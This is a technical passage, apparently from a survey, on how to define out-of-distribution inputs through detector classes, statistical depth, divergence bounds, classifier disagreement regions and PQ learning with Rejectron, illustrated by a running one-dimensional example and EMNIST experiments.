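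All these measures compare P with a particular Q, and a detector that suits one Q may be useless for another. The threshold that flags everything above 1.1, for example, misses every negative number. Abbasi, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, studied this problem in classifiers with an extra output for rejecting inputs. In a toy example with two crescent-shaped classes, a classifier trained with OOD points clustered around part of one crescent still confidently misclassified OOD points near the uncovered parts. A classifier trained with OOD points around both crescents rejected them. Abbasi and colleagues assume it is known which datasets are OOD, and ask which of them is best to train on.

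### The smallest false-alarm rate for a point

A version of the definition for single inputs needs no Q. It asks how many false alarms a detector in G must cause in order to flag x:

c_G(x) = inf {P(g = 1) : g in G, g(x) = 1}.

An input is then OOD at level α if c_G(x) ≤ α.

Statisticians have long studied this quantity, which they call depth. *Mathematics and the Picturing of Data* (Tukey, 1975) defines the depth of a value in an ordered list as its position counting from the nearer end, and extends the idea to points in the plane by drawing lines through them. *General Notions of Statistical Depth Function* (Zuo and Serfling, 2000) gives a general form for any class of closed sets, in which the depth of x is the smallest probability of any set in the class that contains x. If each detector flags the inputs in one of these sets, the depth of x is the smallest false-alarm rate among detectors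 that flag x. The general form reduces to Tukey's halfspace depth when the class is the set of halfspaces.

On the line, a halfspace is everything on one side of a threshold. Flagging 0.2 therefore requires flagging either everything up to 0.2, which has probability 0.25 under P, or everything from 0.2 upwards, which has probability 0.75. The depth of 0.2 is the smaller of these probabilities, 0.25. The table adds two classes of intervals and the class of all functions.

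| Input | Thresholds in both directions | Intervals at least 0.1 wide | All intervals | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thresholds correctly flag 1.2 as out-of-distribution, but they make 0.5 one of the least out-of-distribution inputs, even though P never produces it. Every point in the gap between the two intervals is a median of P, and a median of a continuous distribution on a line always has depth 0.5, the maximum possible. Any threshold that flags 0.5 must also flag all of one interval.

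This insensitivity to gaps is deliberate. Zuo and Serfling want depth to fall steadily from a single centre, and accept that it will then tend not to reflect separate peaks. They also prove, under some conditions on the class, that if every set in the class is convex, the points above any given depth form a convex region. If such a region contains 0.2 and 0.8, it must contain 0.5.

Halfspace depth has two advantages over density. It can tell central points from peripheral ones when the density is flat (Dutta, Ghosh and Chaudhuri, 2011, *Some intriguing properties of Tukey's half-space depth*). And for one-dimensional inputs, it doesn't change when the inputs are relabeled in a way that preserves their order. In the bead factory, 4% of beads are no larger than the 0.2 mm bead and 36% are at least as large as the 0.8 mm one, so all three engineers would compute depths of 0.04 and 0.36, whether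 they record diameter, area or volume.

In higher dimensions, linear changes of coordinates don't affect halfspace depth, but a nonlinear change can turn a flat boundary into a curved one. The false-alarm rates stay the same only if we transform the detectors in G along with the inputs, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density cut-offs becomes a question about how to justify G.

### When every point is easy to flag

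The point definition fails for the class of intervals, because an interval can shrink around any point. The interval from 0.19 to 0.21 flags 0.2 with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and narrower intervals bring the rate arbitrarily close to zero. Every number on the line is therefore OOD at every level, including all the numbers that P produces. The class of all functions has the same problem because it includes the intervals. A finite VC dimension does not prevent the problem, since intervals have VC dimension 2.

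Requiring intervals to be at least 0.1 wide restores a useful distinction, since any interval that flags 0.2 must then also flag at least 0.125 of P's probability, while an interval can flag 0.5 without flagging any. The minimum width determines how large a gap must be to count. With a minimum of 0.3, any interval containing 0.5 also covers a length of at least 0.1 within P's support, so it flags at least 0.125 of P's probability. Width also depends on the units and coordinates, so this requirement loses the invariance that thresholds had.

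This problem arises because the definition lets us choose the detector after seeing x. Even with thresholds, flagging every input with a depth of at most 5% flags both the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of P, so the false-alarm rate is 10%. With intervals, every input is flagged and the rate is 100%. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* avoids this by requiring a predetermined test statistic, although the statistic may be any measurable function of the input. Fixing the detector in advance controls the false-alarm rate but gives no reason to prefer the interval from 0.19 to 0.21 over any other interval with the same probability.

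In high dimensions, even halfspaces are too rich a class. For a standard Gaussian, the halfspace that flags x with the lowest false-alarm rate has its boundary through x and faces directly away from the centre. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that a single standard normal variable exceeds the distance of x from the centre. Draws from the image-sized Gaussian in the discussion of typical sets lie about 55 from the centre, which gives a rate of about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹. Nearly every draw from P would therefore count as OOD at any false-alarm level a designer might choose.

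Dutta and colleagues prove that in the limiting case of infinitely many independent Gaussian coordinates whose variances have a finite sum, a random draw has halfspace depth zero with probability one, even though the centre has depth 0.5. *Concerns with functional depth* (2013) likewise finds that the class of continuous linear functions is often much too large in infinite dimensions. In one of its examples, a random curve has depth zero with probability one even when the detectors can only compare its values at two points in time.

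### A shifted distribution made of ordinary points

Suppose the sensor in the running example jams and returns 0.2 every time, so Q puts all its probability on 0.2. The threshold divergence between Q and P is then 1.5 out of a possible 2, because the best threshold flags every reading up to 0.2, which includes all of Q and a quarter of P. If the sensor instead jams at 0.5, a reading that P never produces, the best threshold flags all of Q and half of P, so the divergence is only 1. By this measure, Q is further from P when the sensor is stuck on the ordinary reading of 0.2.

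The reversal occurs because, when G contains the opposite of each of its detectors, the divergence between P and a distribution that always returns x is 2(1 − c_G(x)). This is smallest at the median, which here lies in the gap. Enlarging G to include intervals raises both divergences to 2, which removes the reversal, but 0.5 still doesn't score as the stranger reading.

A single reading of 0.2 is ordinary, so the jam can be detected only from a run of them. A shifted distribution may therefore contain no OOD points. A less artificial example is Q uniform on [0.1, 0.4]. Its threshold divergence from P is 1, although every point in that interval has a depth of at least 0.125.

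A small divergence also doesn't guarantee that P could have produced every input from Q. If Q draws from P 99% of the time and otherwise from [1.1, 1.3], the threshold divergence is only 0.02, even though P produces nothing in that interval.

With two tolerances, the separation definition for distributions matches the definition for points more closely. If a detector's false-alarm rate is at most α, so is the smallest false-alarm rate of every input it flags. So if Q is OOD with tolerances α and β, at least a fraction 1 − β of its draws are OOD points at level α for the same class G. With thresholds and α = 5%, neither jammed sensor is OOD. The divergence gives a different impression because it also counts separations that cause many false alarms. Intervals make both sensors OOD at any tolerance, but only because they make every point OOD.

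### Detectors built from the model's own class

G so far has been a free choice. Ben-David and colleagues derive it from F, the class of classifiers that the learner can choose from. For each pair of classifiers in F, their G contains a detector that flags the inputs on which the two disagree. They then prove that for every classifier h in F,

error under Q ≤ error under P + ½ d_G(P, Q) + λ,

where λ is the smallest total error, under P plus under Q, that any single classifier in F achieves. The proof compares h with the classifier that achieves λ. The set on which those two disagree is one that a detector in G flags, so its probability can change by at most half the divergence between P and Q. *Domain Adaptation* extends this kind of bound to other loss functions, using a related measure called discrepancy distance.

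The bound gives a principled reason to care about the divergence, but it is often too loose to be useful. Aaronson and colleagues object that the divergence can reach its maximum when only a single irrelevant pixel changes. In their example of cat and dog photos, the top-left pixel is red in some photos and yellow in others, so if G contains a detector that reads only that pixel, the detector separates the two groups perfectly. They think the divergence is almost never small in the cases that matter in practice.

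The two jammed sensors show the same weakness. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, so G consists of intervals, and both sensors have a divergence of 2 from P. The bound on the error under Q is then at least 1, so it doesn't constrain the error. But a threshold that makes no errors on P must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Every such threshold labels 0.2 correctly, while some, such as 0.55, label 0.5 incorrectly. The bound treats the two sensors alike because G includes disagreements between classifiers that no learner would choose after seeing the training labels, such as the thresholds at 0.19 and 0.21.

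## Defining out-of-distribution by disagreement among classifiers that fit the training distribution

The training labels rule out most thresholds on the line, including those at 0.19 and 0.21, so one can discard them before asking which inputs remain in doubt. Let f* be the true labelling, and assume for now that F contains it. The version space V is the set of functions in F that match f* on P with probability 1. The disagreement region DIS(V) is the set of inputs on which at least two functions in V give different labels:

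V = {f in F : P(f ≠ f*) = 0}

DIS(V) = {x : f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x) for some f₁, f₂ in V}

The disagreement definition calls x OOD when x lies in the region where classifiers that fit the training distribution disagree. The idea comes from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label. The program doesn't need labels outside this region, because all the remaining candidate classifiers already agree there. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) gives the formal version.

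On the line, V contains the thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6. They disagree about 0.5, so 0.5 is OOD, even though no threshold can flag it without also flagging half of P. The point 1.2 is not OOD under this definition because every threshold in V labels it 1, even though P produces nothing there and a threshold can flag it without flagging any of P.

| Input | OOD by support? | OOD by separation (thresholds, α = 5%)? | OOD by disagreement (thresholds)? |
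|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no | no | no |
| 0.4 | no | no | yes |
| 0.5 | yes | no | yes |
| 1.2 | yes | yes | no |

The three definitions agree only on 0.2. An input can lie in both the support and the disagreement region. For example, the threshold at 0.4 mislabels the input 0.4 but still belongs to V, because a single point has probability zero under P.

Whether 1.2 should count as OOD depends on what the flag is for. If it is meant to prevent wrong labels, 1.2 needs no flag as long as the true labeling function is a threshold. A technician who wants to know about readings the sensor has never produced before would want 1.2 flagged, but the disagreement definition doesn't flag it.

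Whether 1.2 is OOD also depends on F. If F contains intervals as well as thresholds, 1.2 becomes OOD, because the interval from 0.5 to 1 fits P perfectly but labels 1.2 as 0. The input −1 does not become OOD, because any interval that contains −1 and the right half of P also contains the left half, where the labels are 0. Adding functions to F can add OOD inputs but never remove them. If F contains all functions, every input is OOD, since changing a function's value at one point leaves its error under P unchanged. Similarly, a cat photo with a yellow top-left pixel is OOD if F contains the rule that swaps the two names.

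### Tolerating a small error

No learner can distinguish an error rate of zero from a very small one, so a more practical version space keeps every function with error at most ε:

V_ε = {f in F : P(f ≠ f*) ≤ ε}.

On the line, a threshold a distance s inside either interval has an error of 1.25s. For ε below 0.5, V_ε therefore contains the thresholds from 0.4 − 0.8ε to 0.6 + 0.8ε, and the region where they disagree has probability 2ε under P. With ε = 5%, this region runs from 0.36 to 0.64. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) gives the same factor of two for the thresholds within distance r of a threshold at z, which disagree on [z − r, z + r), a region of probability 2r.

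Other classes produce much more disagreement. Suppose P is uniform on 1,000 inputs, f* is 0 everywhere, and F contains f* and, for each input, a function that equals 1 on that input and 0 elsewhere. Each of these functions has an error of only 0.1%, but for every input, one of them disagrees with f*. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* uses this kind of class as its worst case.

The smallest ε at which an input enters the region measures how strongly the labels determine its classification. It is 0 for the inputs 0.4 and 0.5, 0.25 for 0.2, and 0.5 for 1.2. The halfspace depths of the same inputs were 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The two values add up to 0.5 in this example because the true threshold is a median of P, so ranking inputs by this ε reverses their ranking by halfspace depth.

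### Disagreement as separation by differences

Disagreement is a kind of separation, and the reversal comes from the detectors it uses. If two functions in V_ε differ at x, at least one of them differs from f* there. So x lies in the disagreement region exactly when some detector [f ≠ f*], which flags the inputs where f and f* differ, flags x with a false-alarm rate of at most ε. On the line, these detectors flag intervals with one end at 0.5. An interval that reaches 0.2 must also cover everything from 0.2 to 0.4, which is a quarter of P. The labels therefore stop an interval from shrinking around a point, as the minimum width of 0.1 did earlier, but nobody has to choose a width.

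Without labels, any two functions in F can supply a detector, which flags the inputs where they disagree. The bound from Ben-David and colleagues uses the same kind of detector. They call the function class H and the class of these disagreement sets HΔH, so the divergence in their bound is the HΔH-divergence. For thresholds, the intervals in HΔH that have probability zero under P lie in the gap, below 0, or above 1. Dropping the labels therefore gives the support definition again, apart from a few edge points. If the detector may flag any probability above zero under P, an interval around any input can again be made small enough to qualify, so every input is OOD.

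The divergence is more useful when both functions being compared must come from V. Functions in V never differ on P, so the divergence becomes twice the largest value of Q(f₁ ≠ f₂) over pairs in V. It is 0 for the sensor stuck at 0.2 and 2 for the sensor stuck at 0.5, whereas the unrestricted divergence was 2 for both. If V contains both f* and the trained classifier, the classifier's error under Q is at most half the restricted divergence. *Connecting sufficient conditions for domain adaptation* (2022) points out that earlier work had restricted the divergence to classifiers that are correct on the training data without examining how this affects the rest of Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The restriction can affect the rest of the bound when no function in F is correct on both P and Q, because the function with the smallest total error may then lie outside V.

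A detector chosen from F can miss inputs whose labels the training data don't determine. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give an example with four unit vectors in the plane: u, −u, v and −v. F contains the halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, P is uniform on u and −u, and Q is uniform on all four vectors. The label of u does not determine the label of v, so a careful classifier should abstain on v and −v. But no halfspace in F can flag both, because its boundary separates every vector from its opposite.

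Their remedy is to train a classifier h and treat the inputs h labels 0 separately from those it labels 1. Among the inputs h labels 0, a function in F disagrees with h exactly where that function equals 1, so disagreement with h becomes separation by F. On the line, if h is the threshold at 0.45, it labels inputs from 0.45 upward as 1. Among these inputs, the threshold at 0.6 separates 0.5 from everything P produces.

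### PQ learning

So far P has been known. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use disagreement in a setting where the learner has only samples, which they call PQ learning. The learner receives n examples from P, labelled by f*, and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a selective classifier, made up of an ordinary classifier h and a set A of inputs that h may classify. The selective classifier rejects, or abstains on, everything outside A. Two rates measure its performance:

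rejection rate on P = P(x is not in A)

error rate on Q = Q(x is in A and h(x) ≠ f*(x)).

A learner PQ-learns F if, for every f* in F and every P and Q, however P and Q are related, the two rates add up to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner must run in polynomial time, and the number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The rejection rate on P is the false-alarm rate. The bound is on this rate, even though the classifier will face Q, because no learner can guarantee a low rejection rate on Q. If Q lies entirely in the gap, the classifier must either reject all of it or guess. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the rejection rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q (here without the factor of 2), because one can draw from Q by drawing from P and then altering the draw with probability equal to that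 distance.

This bound can be very loose. In their example, a classifier is trained on 100 equally common mushroom species and tested on ten equally common species, nine familiar and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, so the bound permits the classifier to reject almost everything in the test. A second bound is tighter in this example. For inputs that are at most Λ times as probable under Q as under P, the probability under Q of rejecting one is at most Λ times the rejection rate on P. Each familiar species is ten times as common in the test as in training, so a classifier that rejects nothing from P can reject only the new species.

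### Why the learner needs unlabelled test inputs

For thresholds, the learner does not need a sample from Q. It can reject every input between the highest training example labeled 0 and the lowest labeled 1, and it then makes no errors on the inputs it accepts, whatever Q is. When n is large, the rejected interval also has little probability under P.

The class of intervals is harder. Suppose every training example has the label 0. The true function may be 0 everywhere, or it may equal 1 on an interval that contains no training example. Almost every new input differs from all the training examples, so the training data leave its label open. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, warn that abstaining on all such inputs can mean abstaining on the entire test set, even when Q = P. If the learner instead predicts 0 everywhere, every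 prediction will be wrong when Q is concentrated on an interval where the true label is 1.

A learner that sees the unlabelled test inputs can limit its errors by rejecting those in any gap that contains more than k of them and predicting 0 on the rest. The true interval lies in a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors. Goldwasser and colleagues compare many test inputs in one gap to a cluster of lung scans from a new disease, each of which might look normal on its own.

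This requirement limits where PQ learning applies, since a monitor that accepts or rejects each input as it arrives has no batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that rejecting inputs after the fact can still be useful. For example, an image filter could run once a day and send suspicious pictures to a person.

### Rejectron and URejectron

Their algorithm for labelled training data, Rejectron, has four steps:

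1. Train a classifier h that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Accept every input to begin with.
3. Find a function c in F that agrees with h on all the training examples and disagrees with h on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
4. If these disagreements make up at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, stop. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 3.

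The true function f* fits the training examples, so it is always a candidate for c. So when the algorithm stops, h disagrees with f* and does not abstain on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. Each completed round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε completed rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training example, and if F has finite VC dimension, it will rarely reject a new draw from P either.

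An ordinary training routine can carry out step 3 on an artificial dataset that contains each training example n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and each accepted test input once with the opposite of h's label. Disagreeing with h on one training example adds n + 1 errors, which is more than a function could make on all the accepted test inputs together, so the function with the fewest errors on this dataset is the required c.

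Suppose h is the threshold at 0.45 on the line, and half the test inputs are 0.5 and half are 1.2. The threshold at 0.55 fits the training data but disagrees with h on the inputs at 0.5, so Rejectron can reject everything from 0.45 up to 0.55. No threshold that fits the training data disagrees with h at 1.2, so the algorithm stops and labels 1.2 as 1. It also labels 0.42 as 0, even though 0.42 is in the disagreement region, because no test input fell in that part of the region. Rejectron therefore rejects only the parts of the region where enough test inputs fall, so whether it rejects an input depends on the rest of the batch.

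URejectron also chooses which inputs to reject, but without using training labels. It searches for two functions in F that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, which amounts to separating the two samples with a detector from HΔH. Its set A can therefore be used with any classifier that fits the training data, and the method extends to problems with more than two labels. However, it requires a training routine for differences of functions, and it may reject inputs unnecessarily. In the example above, URejectron would also reject 1.2, because the thresholds at 1.1 and 1.3 agree on every training input but disagree on 1.2.

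### The cost of an arbitrary Q

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron's rejection rate on P is at most r and its error rate on Q is at most 2r, where

r = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

and d is the VC dimension of F. For intervals, with d = 2 and δ = 5%, 10,000 examples of each kind guarantee a rejection rate of at most 13% and an error rate of at most 26%. A million of each bring these down to 1.5% and 3.1%. A similar guarantee covers the test inputs themselves when an adversary who knows f*, h and all the data replaces as many of them as it likes.

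Apart from logarithmic factors, r shrinks as √(d/n), whereas the error in ordinary learning, where Q = P, shrinks as d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes. In a small version of their construction, P is uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to 40,000, Q is uniform on the first 200, and f* equals 1 at exactly one of those 200 numbers. A training sample of 5,000 will miss about 176 of the 200. If the learner rejects the unseen numbers, it rejects 0.44% of P. If it labels them 0, it will probably mislabel the number where f* equals 1, and its expected error on Q is also 0.44%. Labelling them all 1 would be wrong almost every time. By comparison, d/n is 0.02%. More test inputs would not help, because Q is the same whichever number has label 1.

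### Experiments on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the simplest form of URejectron on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They trained on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t). Each of the two test sets had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. The other half of the "natural" set consisted of capitals. For the adversarial set, the researchers found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing the brightness of a single pixel in each copy by at most 4 levels out of 256.

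The experiments replaced the several rounds with one model trained to distinguish training images from test images, and rejected the images that this model scored as most typical of the test set. On both test sets, a suitable cut-off gave both a low rejection rate on P and a low error rate on the accepted images. A user could choose the cut-off by measuring rejections on held-out training images, but would need test labels to check the error rate.

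For comparison, the researchers ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from training data alone:

| Images | Rejection rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| lower-case letters, from P | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| natural set, half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| adversarial set, half near-copies | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals well, so unlabelled test data was not needed for that shift. It failed on the near-copies, which is unsurprising because an adversary can repeat any single mistake that a classifier accepts. Each copied image was a genuine lower-case letter from the same collection as the training data, so only the repetition made it suspicious. The reported 76.78% looks too high for a set that is half ordinary letters, and may describe the near-copies alone.

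### Choosing when to abstain

PQ learning limits errors and rejections separately. In their work on optimal abstention, Kalai and Kanade instead charge 1 for each error and a smaller fixed cost γ for each abstention. Their method chooses a probability of abstaining, aᵢ, for each test input xᵢ so as to minimize

max over g in V of (1/n) Σ [γaᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) · 1{g(xᵢ) ≠ h(xᵢ)}],

where V is now the set of functions in F that fit the training sample. This is the worst average cost that any candidate for the truth could impose. The learner can compute it without knowing P, Q or f*.

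The intervals example shows how this differs from abstaining wherever functions in V disagree. Suppose all the training labels are 0, h predicts 0 everywhere, γ is 0.1, and 100 test inputs fall into 100 different gaps. Functions in V disagree on every one of these inputs, and abstaining on all of them gives an average loss of 0.1. Never abstaining gives an average loss of at most 0.01, because the true interval fits into only one gap. If 50 of the inputs instead share a gap, never abstaining could give an average loss of 0.5, while abstaining on those 50 limits it to 0.06.

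Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected average loss is at most γ times the total variation distance between P and Q, plus 2d log₂(3n)/n. When Q = P, the first term vanishes and the rate is close to that of ordinary learning. This doesn't contradict the √(d/n) lower bound, because the guarantee doesn't separately bound the rejection rate on P. A refined bound counts only the part of Q that exceeds k times P in the first term, but multiplies the second term by k. In the mushroom example, k = 10 reduces the first term from 0.91γ to 0.1γ.

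These classification algorithms are also hard to run efficiently, because they rely on a routine that finds the function in F with the fewest errors on arbitrary data, which is NP-hard for many simple classes. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade need only a routine that tolerates noise in one direction, and they prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard as this task. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that, when an algorithm must work for every P, PQ learning is also equivalent to testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. An efficient algorithm for halfspaces that worked for every P would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. The same paper gives an efficient algorithm for a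 learner that can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. Assumptions about P also help, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives PQ learners with explicit running times for well-behaved training distributions.

### When the truth changes or lies outside F

All these guarantees assume that f* belongs to F and stays the same at test time. Suppose the pass mark on the line moves from 0.5 to 0.3 after training. Every threshold in V labels 0.35 as 0, so they all agree, but the correct label is now 1. Unlabelled test inputs would not reveal the change either. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of a classifier for illegal images, where f* stays fixed only until the law changes.

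The other assumption can also fail undetected. Suppose readings above 1.1 indicate a broken part, so their true label is 0. The threshold at 0.5 is still perfect on P, and every function in V still assigns 1.2 the label 1. The training data can't reveal the mistake, because the true function is an interval, which the class lacks, and it differs from a threshold only where P produces no readings. The term λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound covers this case. If Q is uniform on [1.15, 1.25], λ is 0.5, since the best threshold gets all of Q right but half of P wrong. But calculating λ requires labels from Q.

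A weaker assumption is that some function in F has an error of at most η on both P and Q, with η known. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on Q plus its rejection rate on P is below √(η/8). In their construction for η = 2%, ten special inputs each have probability 1% under P and are always labelled 0 in training. Q is uniform on these ten, and one of them, which the learner cannot identify, has the label 1 at test time. Rejecting all ten means rejecting 10% of P, and labelling them all 0 means an error rate of 10% on Q. Both rates are ten times the probability under P of the one input whose label changes.

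Rejectron comes within a constant factor of this limit if it gives less weight to training examples, but the constants are large. With η = 2% and unlimited data, the theorem guarantees only an error rate below 44% and a rejection rate below 80%. The guarantee therefore loses most of its practical value when F is even slightly imperfect. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a different benchmark for a classifier's error and obtains sharper rates with it, again without limiting the amount of shift.

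### When a different training distribution is better

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) shows that a difference between P and Q can help a learner. Test performance can improve when the mix of tasks in training differs from the mix in the test, even if the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose 90% of test inputs come from one task and 10% from another, and the error on each task is inversely proportional to its number of training examples. A 75–25 training split then gives an average test error 20% lower than a 90–10 split of the same size, because adding examples of the rarer task lowers the average error more than removing examples of the common task raises it.

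Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, notes that earlier examples where a mismatch between training and test distributions helped used fixed learning methods, so a better method might remove the benefit. He therefore allows the best efficient algorithm for each training distribution. Assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, he proves that for some classes of Boolean functions, training on the test distribution fails while training on another distribution succeeds.

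In one of Pérez-Guijarro's constructions, the inputs are n-bit strings, and each function in the class is determined by an n-bit secret key. Anyone who has the key can compute the labels quickly. Without it, no efficient program can predict the labels of random inputs much better than by guessing. Pérez-Guijarro then changes the labels of n special inputs so that together they give the key. If the test distribution is uniform over all inputs, a training set from the same distribution will almost never include a special input. For n = 100, the chance is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ per example. A training set drawn only from the special inputs soon reveals the entire key, and with it the label of every input.

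If P is uniform on those 100 special inputs, almost every test input lies outside P's support, and the total variation distance between P and the test distribution is near its maximum. Yet the disagreement region is empty, because the labels on P leave only one function in V. With enough examples, training on the test distribution would also leave almost no disagreement, but no efficient program could find the function that fits those examples. The disagreement region depends only on which functions fit the data, not on how hard they are to find.

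## Whether an out-of-distribution set can contain in-distribution points

The disagreement definition counts 0.4 as OOD even though 0.4 lies in the support of P. Whether this is a contradiction depends on what "in-distribution" means for a single point, and how often such points occur depends on the function class. Suppose the learner knows P exactly, so that sampling plays no role.

### Three meanings of "in-distribution"

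An input may be in-distribution because it lies in the support of P, which means that every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. It may also be in-distribution because it has positive probability by itself, or because it was drawn from P.

On the line, every number in the two intervals lies in the support, but each has probability zero because P is continuous. A number with probability zero can still be drawn, since every draw produces some number. For a set of OOD inputs, the useful version of the third meaning is how often draws from P land in the set, which is the set's probability under P. It is also the false-alarm rate of a detector that flags exactly that set.

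The exact disagreement region, DIS(V), never contains an input that has positive probability under P. Every function in V matches f* with probability 1, so none can differ from f* at such an input. Suppose the sensor sometimes sticks, so that 1% of the readings from P are exactly 0.4. The threshold at 0.4 mislabels all of them, so it is no longer in V, and 0.4 is no longer in DIS(V).

The same reasoning applies to digital images. A 32 × 32 colour image with 256 levels per pixel value is one of about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possibilities, so any P over such images is discrete, and its support consists of the images with positive probability. The exact region then contains no image from the support, whatever F is. This result has little practical value, because a typical photo has such a tiny probability that nobody could notice an error on it alone. Continuous distributions are a better guide to definitions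 that tolerate small errors.

### Four exact regions

For thresholds in the running example, the exact region is [0.4, 0.6), which includes 0.4 but not 0.6 because the threshold 1[x ≥ t] equals 1 at t itself. With 1[x > t], the region would be (0.4, 0.6]. Either way, the region contains one support point and has probability zero, so a detector that flags it almost surely never raises a false alarm.

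The region also has probability zero whenever F is countable. It is the union, over all f in V, of the sets on which f differs from f*. Each of these sets has probability zero, so their countable union does too. The region can still contain many support points. For example, let P be uniform on [0, 1], let f* be 0 everywhere, and let F contain f* and, for each rational number, the function that equals 1 at that number and 0 elsewhere. Every rational number is then OOD, so every interval contains OOD points, yet a draw from P is almost surely irrational.

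If the function class contains only continuous real-valued functions, such as those that convert a sensor reading into a temperature, the out-of-distribution set contains no points in the support of the training distribution. Two continuous functions that differ at x also differ on some open interval around x. If x is in the support, this interval has positive probability, so the two functions cannot both match f* with probability 1.

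Which points outside the support are out-of-distribution still depends on F. If F contains all continuous functions, the out-of-distribution set is everything outside the support, because f* plus the distance from x to the support is a continuous function that matches f* on the support and differs from it everywhere else. If F contains only straight lines, the set is empty, since two lines that match on an interval match everywhere. Continuity keeps points in the support out of the set, but classifiers lose this guarantee even when they compute a continuous score before rounding it to a label. The scores x − 0.4 and x − 0.5 are both continuous, but labelling an input 1 when its score is at least zero produces the thresholds at 0.4 and 0.5, which give 0.4 different labels.

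A small change to the class with the rational numbers gives the worst case. Let F contain the zero function and, for every real number in [0, 1], the function that equals 1 at that number and 0 elsewhere. P is again uniform on [0, 1] and f* is again 0. The VC dimension is 1, because for any single point some function in F equals 1 there, but no function in F equals 1 at two points. Each function matches f* at all but at most one point, and a single point has probability zero, so V is the whole class. But for every x in [0, 1], some function in V equals 1 at x, so the region is the entire interval. Every draw from P is therefore OOD, which makes the false-alarm rate 100%. The argument for countable classes fails because a union of uncountably many sets with probability zero can have any probability.

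The same thing happens with a less contrived class, the intervals. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) considers the closed intervals [a, b] with a ≤ b, which include the single points [a, a]. If P is uniform on [0, 1] and all the labels are 0, the single-point intervals all fit, and the region again has probability 1. If the class instead contains the zero function and only intervals with a < b, the exact region is empty, so a small change in how the class is defined takes the region's probability from 1 to 0.

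Treating functions that match with probability 1 as the same function, as probability theory often does, is not a good way to avoid the problem. The thresholds at 0.45 and 0.55 would then also count as the same function, so the disagreement definition could no longer flag 0.5 as out-of-distribution.

### What a small tolerance changes

The tolerant version space V_ε gives a more realistic answer. For thresholds, its disagreement region has probability 2ε, so the region contains readings that P regularly produces. For the class of all single-point functions, the region has probability 1 for every ε, including zero.

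Continuity keeps support points out of the region only when ε = 0. If ε is positive, we can add a spike to f* at 0.2 that is narrow enough to keep the error below ε, and the resulting function is still continuous. The same works at every other support point, so the region contains all of them. Some countable classes behave similarly. If F contains the intervals with rational endpoints and all the labels are 0, the region at ε = 0 is the set of rational numbers, but any positive ε allows short intervals around every point, so the region then contains every point.

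| Class | P | Support points in the exact region | Probability of the exact region | Probability with a small tolerance ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | running example | 0.4 | 0 | 2ε |
| Zero and single rational points | uniform on [0, 1] | the rationals | 0 | 0 |
| Closed intervals with rational endpoints, all labels 0 | uniform on [0, 1] | the rationals | 0 | 1 |
| All continuous functions | running example | none | 0 | 1 |
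| Zero and all single points | uniform on [0, 1] | all | 1 | 1 |

A limit on steepness makes continuity useful again. If every function in F has a slope between -10 and 10, the difference between f and f* changes by at most 20 per unit. If they differ by 1 at the input 0.2, they must also differ at every input within 0.05 of it, an interval that has 12.5% of P's probability. So for ε below 12.5%, no function in V_ε can differ from f* by 1 at 0.2. But a difference of 0.01 could be confined to an interval with only 0.125% of P's probability, so the definition must also specify how large a difference counts.

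Hanneke calls the set of inputs that stay in the region for every positive tolerance the "disagreement core". On the line, the core is [0.4, 0.6], so the choice between ≥ and > no longer matters. In many problems, the core is the boundary between the two labels.

According to Hanneke, the core typically has positive probability when the true function is simpler than the class allows. Suppose F contains all unions of two intervals, P is uniform on [0, 1], and the true function is a single interval. A very short second interval could be added anywhere outside the true one, or a very short gap could split the true one anywhere inside it, so every input is in the core. If the true function is instead a union of two separate intervals, the core contains only their four endpoints.

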